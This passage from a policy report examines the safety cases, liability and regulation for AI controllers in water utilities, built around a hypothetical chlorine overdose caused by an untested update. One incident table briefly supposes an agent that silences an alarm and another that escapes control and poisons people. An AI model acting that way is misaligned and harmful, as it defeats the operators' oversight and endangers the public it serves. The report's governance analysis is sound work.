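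Assessors also depend on data that the developer selects. ONR warns that intellectual property may make it harder for companies to get evidence from AI suppliers. A utility should therefore secure access to test results and training records before it signs a contract, while it can still choose another supplier. It should also keep its own log of every command at the gateway, so that an assessor can see the controller's mistakes without relying on the supplier's summary.

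### Who should judge the case

| | Operator | Hired assessor | State regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Low, because it wants the savings | Moderate, because it wants more work from the same client | Usually high, but weaker if the government wants rapid adoption |
| Skill | Knows the plant, but often not the model | May know both, but few people do | Can compare many plants, but may lack AI specialists |
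| Access | Staff and plant at any hour, but often not the training data | Whatever the contract permits | Whatever the law permits, often through occasional visits |

ONR's sandbox shows how a regulator's independence can come under pressure. One of its aims was to accelerate the use of AI, which could make it awkward for the same staff to refuse an application later. ONR says a separate team will make any formal decisions, which is a good safeguard. The sandbox also relied on a temporary government grant. ONR is considering industry funding for future sandboxes, which might keep the work going but would mean that companies pay for advice from the body that judges them.

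The operator should write the safety case, because its staff have to understand the plant's limits. The regulator should choose the assessor and make the final decision. The operator should pay the same fee whether the assessor recommends approval or refusal. If 100 utilities use the same controller, one team could study its model thoroughly while others examine each plant. A second team should then check the first team's work, since one mistake could affect all 100 plants.

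### Questions before approving action without human approval

Any answer in the right-hand column should stop approval until the company fixes the problem, even if every other answer is good.

| Question for the company | Answer that should stop approval |
|---|---|
| What exactly may the software do, and which version will do it? | "It optimises the works", or the supplier can change the version without a new review |
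| What is the worst command it could send, and what would stop that command? | Only the software's training would stop it |
| What does the protection share with the controller? | The same probe, or nobody has checked |
| Which conditions has nobody tested, and what happens in them? | The software keeps its authority |
| May the assessor choose some tests and see every result? | The supplier selects the tests or withholds the failures |
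| Can tonight's staff take over every affected plant in time? | They need advance notice, or their slowest drill exceeds the time limit |
| Can the service run for a month without the AI? | Nobody has tried running without it for even a day |
| What evidence would make the company withdraw permission, and who would act on it? | "We would hold a meeting" |
| Who loses money if the assessor refuses? | The assessor |

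The example utility fails the question about takeovers, so it should not get approval for its full top claim. It could reapply for pump schedules alone, and the assessor could then focus on whether the tanks always hold enough water for a safe return to conventional pumping.

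## Assigning responsibility and liability

Even a controller with a sound safety case will sometimes fail. Someone then has to compensate the people it harmed, explain what happened and fix the cause, and these tasks may fall to different parties.

### One overdose, six parties

Suppose the example utility wins approval for chlorine dosing and then gets careless. The integrator, the engineering firm that connected the AI to the plant, has implemented the dose ceiling of 3 milligrams per litre as a fixed maximum pump speed, so the maximum dose rises to 6 milligrams per litre when the flow halves. The model's developer can install updates remotely without asking. The valve on the safety trip has not moved for two years.

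One afternoon the developer installs an update it describes as minor. At 1:00 that night a pump fails at the south works, and the operator goes to deal with it. At 1:10 the flow at the north works halves, and the new version responds by running the dosing pump at full speed. The water loses the usual 1 milligram of chlorine per litre but still contains 5 milligrams per litre, ten times the normal level. At 1:50 this water reaches the probe and an alarm sounds. The trip signals the outlet valve to close, but the valve has seized.

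The operator finishes at the south works at 2:15 and then takes 40 minutes to contain the fault at the north works. Overdosed water reaches the first homes at 2:40, 15 minutes before the fault is contained. About 100,000 litres gets through, a day's supply for 500 people. Managers hear of it at 3:00 but wait for laboratory results and warn nobody until 9:00. By then several people have stomach pains, a family's aquarium fish have died, and a bakery has thrown away a batch of dough.

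| Party | What it controlled | What it knew | What it could owe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | Staffing, valve tests, the supplier's access, the public warning | The valve test was overdue, and one person covered two works | Compensation to customers, a report to the regulator, possibly a fine |
| Integrator | The ceiling on the dose | The same pump speed gives a higher dose at low flow | Damages to the utility; possibly compensation to customers |
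| Model developer | The update and its tests | In one test, the new version ran the pump at full speed | Compensation to customers, damages to the utility |
| Night operator | Which alarm to handle first | Chlorine was high from 1:50, but not that the model had changed | Reasonable care and an honest account |
| Regulator | The conditions of approval, inspections | What the safety case contained | An explanation and stricter conditions; rarely damages |
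| Ministry | The national target and its deadline | Utilities were hurrying to meet it | An answer to parliament; perhaps money or a later deadline |

The developer ignored the test result because it assumed the ceiling would prevent an overdose. The integrator assumed the model would never run the pump at full speed when the flow was low. One conversation between them would have exposed the problem, and the utility, which hired both firms, was best placed to arrange it.

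### Gaps in responsibility

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that people can fairly hold someone responsible for a machine only if that person can predict and control what it does. The maker of an ordinary machine usually can. But a machine that keeps learning while in use may follow rules that its maker neither wrote nor could have foreseen, so nobody has enough control to deserve blame. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that sometimes nobody can be held responsible under the traditional idea of responsibility.

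The overdose is not one of these cases, because several people could have predicted that an untested update might cause a bad dose, even though nobody could have predicted each dose. Their mistakes involved a valve, a ceiling and an update, all of which they controlled. There could be a real gap in responsibility only if everyone had worked carefully and the controller had still failed in a way that no reasonable test would have revealed.

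Even if no one is to blame, a court can make a company pay for harm, and this is fair when the company chose the risk and profits from it. Sharma and Pursiainen describe a more common problem, that autonomy makes it unclear how responsibility is divided among designers, operators and owners. In the overdose case, each of the six parties can blame the other five.

### Blaming the operator

The operator is at the greatest risk of unfair blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. An operator who serves as a "moral crumple zone" takes the blame for a failure, which protects the technology's reputation. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where official accounts stressed operator error even though an indicator light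 had misled the operators about a valve that was stuck open.

A press release about the overdose could truthfully state that the operator took 65 minutes to contain the fault after the alarm, and that an immediate response would have protected every home, since a 40-minute response starting at 1:50 would have ended at 2:30, ten minutes before the water arrived. But the operator was already dealing with a failed pump, and if both alarms had the same priority on the screen, nothing indicated that the second was more urgent.

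Investigators can ask whether another competent operator, with the same screens and training, would probably have done the same. If so, disciplining the operator will not prevent the next chlorine overdose. An operator who silenced the alarm to get some sleep would still deserve blame, even if the utility was also at fault for having only one person on duty.

### A duty that the utility cannot hand over

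Another answer to Matthias is that a utility's duty to supply safe water stays with the utility, whoever does the work. Customers usually cannot choose another water company or inspect the model. The utility chose the developer and the integrator, and decided how many staff work at night.

A British case supports this view. In July 1988 a relief tanker driver put 20 tonnes of aluminium sulphate into the wrong tank at an unstaffed waterworks near Camelford in Cornwall. The waterworks supplied about 20,000 people. The driver did not work for the water authority, but a court later convicted the authority of causing a public nuisance. The authority had also taken more than two weeks to tell the public what was in the water.

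The argument settles whom customers should turn to first, but not who should ultimately bear the cost. If the overdose costs the utility £500,000 and it recovers nothing, its 200,000 customers, including those the overdose made ill, will pay an average of £2.50 each through their bills. The developer will also have less reason to test its next update. The utility therefore needs a way to recover money from the companies that contributed to the harm.

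### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" AI systems. These include safety components used in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure and road traffic, and in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Companies that put such systems on the market or into service under their own names, called providers, must test and document them, monitor them after sale and report serious incidents. A utility that uses one must keep its logs for at least six months and assign competent people to oversee it.

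These duties do not yet apply to infrastructure. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. According to Cooley (2026), the main reason was that the technical standards companies would need to show compliance were late.

The regulation also rewrote the definition of a safety component. The new definition excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of performance, efficiency, automation or convenience, but includes any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. AI that controls chlorine dosing probably qualifies, since both its purpose and its failures affect health. There is a good argument for excluding a controller that only sets pump schedules to save electricity, provided that a bad schedule cannot empty the tanks.

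The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), which appeared two months before the amendment, take a narrower view. They require the AI itself to perform a directly protective function, and they exclude systems that only optimise a service. They list AI that serves as a water pressure sensor as high-risk, but not AI that forecasts imbalances on a power grid, even though the Commission accepts that a bad forecast could affect the grid's stability. Neither example closely resembles a controller that sets doses, so a utility should not assume that the draft puts its controller outside the rules.

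Under the draft, companies should also consider whether a backup could prevent the harm, so an independent trip might take a controller out of the high-risk category. This rewards good engineering, but it would be a mistake to apply it to an untested trip. At the example utility, someone could have cited the valve, even though it had seized, to argue that the AI needed less supervision.

Two other limits depend on the utility rather than the danger. Under the draft, a system is high-risk only if a government has formally designated its user as a critical entity, so one town's controller might be covered while an identical one in the next town is not. Systems already in service on 2 December 2027 are exempt from the duties until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. According to Cooley, a supplier that has sold one unit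 before the deadline can keep selling the same model afterwards. If retraining counts as a significant design change, the update in the overdose case could have brought the controller under the law.

Utilities can act without waiting for an answer. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) points out that a critical entity can write the high-risk requirements into its purchasing documents without revealing its designation. Any other utility can ask for the same terms.

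### The new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) will affect the overdose case more directly. It makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products whether or not they were careless, and it counts software as a product. The recital in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495* treats AI providers as manufacturers. The directive covers products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 directive unless they are later modified so substantially that they count as new.

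Its effect on the people in the example differs:

| Who suffered the loss | Can they claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| Customers with stomach pains | Yes, if they show an injury; compensation for pain depends on national law |
| The family with dead fish | Yes, because this is private property |
| The bakery | No, because it used the dough only for business |
| The utility, for flushing its pipes | No, because only natural persons can claim |

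The bakery and the utility have to rely on contracts or other national law. Customers could claim against the developer, and probably against the integrator as the maker of the combined system. They could probably also claim against the utility, because the directive defines a product broadly enough to include tap water. The operator's delay would not reduce what the developer owes customers.

The developer also could not defend itself by showing that the software was safe when the utility bought it, because the defect came from an update under the developer's control. A manufacturer may have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. According to Product Law Perspective (2026), the directive removes that defence for updates under the manufacturer's control, but the directive's recitals suggest that it survives while the manufacturer controls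 the product. The defence would not help this developer under either interpretation, because its own test revealed the problem.

Claimants still have to prove a defect, an injury and a link between them, but courts can order companies to disclose evidence. If the developer refused to hand over the test result, the court would presume that the software was defective. Product Law Perspective notes that contracts cannot take these rights away from injured people. Companies can still agree among themselves how to share the cost of compensation.

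Each country must write the directive into its own law, and many are late. By August, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished (Reed Smith, *EU Product Liability Directive*, 2026). Germany's new law takes effect on 9 December (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026). The Austrian government had not sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). Customers there may have to rely on older law for a while, since a directive does not by itself bind private companies.

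The directive requires proof of a defect but not of fault, and a defect is difficult to prove when a learned model makes an unusual choice. In October, members of the European Parliament disagreed about whether to bring back separate liability rules for AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

### Montana and South Korea

Montana has a law specifically about infrastructure controlled by AI, but it requires very little. *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (Montana Code Annotated, 2025), part of the state's Right to Compute Act, requires a company to write a reasonable risk management policy that takes into account a recognised framework. The company does not have to write this policy until after it has put the system into service. The section does not require the company to test the policy or show it to anyone,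 and a plan prepared under federal requirements is enough.

The original bill would also have required companies to be able to disable the AI's control and return to human control within a reasonable time. Legislators removed this duty before the bill passed, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom*. A Montana water utility could therefore comply with this section even if nobody could run its plant by hand, although other drinking water laws would still apply.

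It is also unclear which controllers the rule covers. The Montana Code Annotated's *Definitions* (2025) limit "critical" AI to systems that make, or substantially influence, a "consequential decision", but do not define that phrase. They exclude systems intended for a "narrow procedural task". A supplier might argue that choosing a chlorine dose is such a task, though the dose can have serious health consequences.

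The Act's main purpose is to limit government restrictions on computing. Under the Act, requiring infrastructure companies to write a risk policy counts as a compelling government interest, but a state agency that wanted a stricter rule, such as a duty to return to human control, might have to defend that rule in court. Protecting drinking water should be a strong defence. Other states may copy the Act. According to the James Madison Institute, which supports such laws, by late 2025 Ohio legislators had introduced a similar bill and New Hampshire was considering a constitutional amendment.

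South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, covers infrastructure more clearly, listing energy supply, drinking water production and nuclear facilities among the areas for "high-impact" AI. Companies that provide such AI must manage its risks, explain its results as far as technically possible, have people supervise it and keep records of these measures. Fines are small, at most 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government promised not to impose any for at least a year. The duties apply to companies that develop AI or offer products and services based on it. A water company that buys a controller for its own plant might count only as a user, so the duties might not apply to it, even though it decides how many people work at night.

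### Laws for AI developers

The best-known American AI safety laws regulate developers of the largest general-purpose models, called frontier models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires these developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, requires incident reports within 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect in 2027 and will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

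Frontier AI laws suit dangers that come from the model itself, such as helping someone make a weapon. They do not address whether a waterworks has a working valve or enough night staff. Infrastructure laws cover the plant but seldom the training of a model in another state. The example utility's developer sells a small model trained on plant data, so the frontier laws would not apply to it.

### Incidents that nobody has to report

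The two groups of laws also produce separate incident reports. In the table, the utility is American and follows drinking water rules, while the developer is subject to California's law.

| Incident | Does the utility report it? | Does the developer report it? |
|---|---|---|
| The overdose, from a small dosing model | Possibly, as a water quality problem | No, the model is too small |
| The same fault, but the trip works | Probably not | No |
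| An agent built on a frontier model silences an alarm, and staff notice in time | Probably not | Usually not, as nobody was hurt |
| A bad update forces 40 utilities back to conventional dosing on one night | Probably not, since each plant kept running | No, if the model is small |
| An agent built on a frontier model escapes control and poisons hundreds of people | Yes | Yes, but to a different agency |

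Even the overdose might go unreported. The US limit for chlorine, 4 milligrams per litre, applies to an annual average, so one night at 5 would not necessarily exceed it. Utilities must warn the public quickly if a short exposure could seriously harm health, but stomach pains may not meet that standard. If the utility does file a report, the form may have no space for the model's version number, in which case the report would not alert other utilities that had installed the same update.

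California's definition of a critical safety incident mainly covers catastrophic harm, injuries from a model escaping control or from tampering with its weights, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. That is reasonable for a law about catastrophes, but it leaves out the near misses that would best help utilities prevent them.

The European system may have a similar gap. Providers of high-risk AI must report serious harm to health and serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, but an overdose that the safety trip stops causes neither. If the provider considers its controller an optimisation tool, it may not report anything.

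A short form could solve much of this. Utilities would file it whenever a protection layer or a person had to stop an AI controller from causing harm, and would name the model, version and supplier. The infrastructure regulator would pass the form to whichever agency oversees AI. When several customers have the same fault, their supplier would send that agency a single report, because no one customer could see the pattern. The forms would take utilities some time, but the example controller should need to be stopped only about once a year.

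### What to settle before operation

The utility should name one senior person accountable for the controller. In the example, this could be the director of operations, who sets staffing and can spend money on valves. That person needs the power to switch off the AI and to refuse an update. British banking rules already require firms to document what each senior manager is responsible for, so that nobody can claim after a failure that a committee was responsible. Cybersecurity agencies also recommend assigning legal accountability and ownership of risks when organisations deploy AI agents, according to Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026), but their advice is not binding.

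The utility's log of commands should also include every reading, alarm and version change, and the supplier should not be able to alter it. The AI Act's six-month retention period is too short, since people can generally bring claims under the new directive for up to ten years after a product goes on sale. At 10 kilobytes for each round of decisions, the example controller would produce about one gigabyte a year, so storage is no obstacle. The supplier should also keep a working copy of every version it has installed, so that investigators can test why the model did what the log records.

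A contract could prevent the surprise update with a clause like this:

> The supplier will not change the model, its settings or its software without the accountable owner's written consent. At least 90 days before a change, the supplier will provide the new version, all test results, and a list of known failures, including any it considers harmless. If a security fault must be fixed sooner, the utility will return to conventional automation until it has tested the change.

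The words "including any that it considers harmless" would have exposed the developer's test. Reed Smith similarly advises companies to specify who is responsible for safety updates and to secure the information they would need to defend against a claim. Under the amended AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers must agree in writing on information and technical access. But if a provider has clearly specified that its AI system is not for high-risk uses, a company that adapts the system for such a use may get no help from that provider. An integrator that wants to build a dosing agent from a general-purpose product should first check for such a restriction.

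Investigators need access to the plant, the test records and the engineers who approved the update, without having to sue for it. Investigators should be separate from the people who decide on punishment or damages. Air accident investigators work this way, because pilots and mechanics speak more openly when the purpose is to prevent the next accident. Courts can still order disclosure of the underlying records, so injured customers would not lose their evidence.

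The utility should compensate customers quickly and then seek to recover the cost from its suppliers, so its contract has to allow that recovery. Many software contracts limit the supplier's liability to a year's fees. Under such a limit, a developer that charges £50,000 a year would owe the utility at most a tenth of the £500,000 that the overdose cost. The utility could negotiate a higher limit or require the developer to carry insurance, though either would raise the price and reduce the savings from the controller.

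Nuclear power offers a stronger model. International conventions make only a plant's operator liable to victims, regardless of fault, and require it to have insurance or other funds. In some countries, public money covers part of the remaining damages. Victims know whom to claim against, but suppliers face fewer consequences for their own mistakes. A similar scheme for water should therefore let the utility recover money from a careless developer.

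### If the supplier fails or withdraws

A supplier may go bankrupt, stop selling to utilities or lose permission to operate in the country. The best protection is a plant that can run for months without the AI. The utility can also require a year's notice of withdrawal and have a third party hold a copy of the model and its documentation for use if the supplier disappears. That copy would keep the controller running for a while, but only engineers who understand it could safely adapt it to a new pump or fix a security fault.

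A bankrupt supplier might be unable to compensate anyone. The Product Liability Directive lets governments use or create compensation schemes for victims in that situation, preferably without public money, but it doesn't oblige them to. A levy on suppliers could pay for such a scheme. If a government has pressed utilities to adopt AI by a deadline, it has a good moral reason to cover any shortfall.

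The government also has to deal with failures that affect many utilities at once. England already has a special administration procedure that keeps water flowing when a water company becomes insolvent, but it does not cover a company that only supplies the controller. A ministry could keep a register of which utilities use each model and arrange in advance for a small team to maintain a failed supplier's software for a limited period. If 100 utilities had to switch off the same controller, the ministry could also set the order, starting with those that had full tanks and staff who had recently run the plant by hand.
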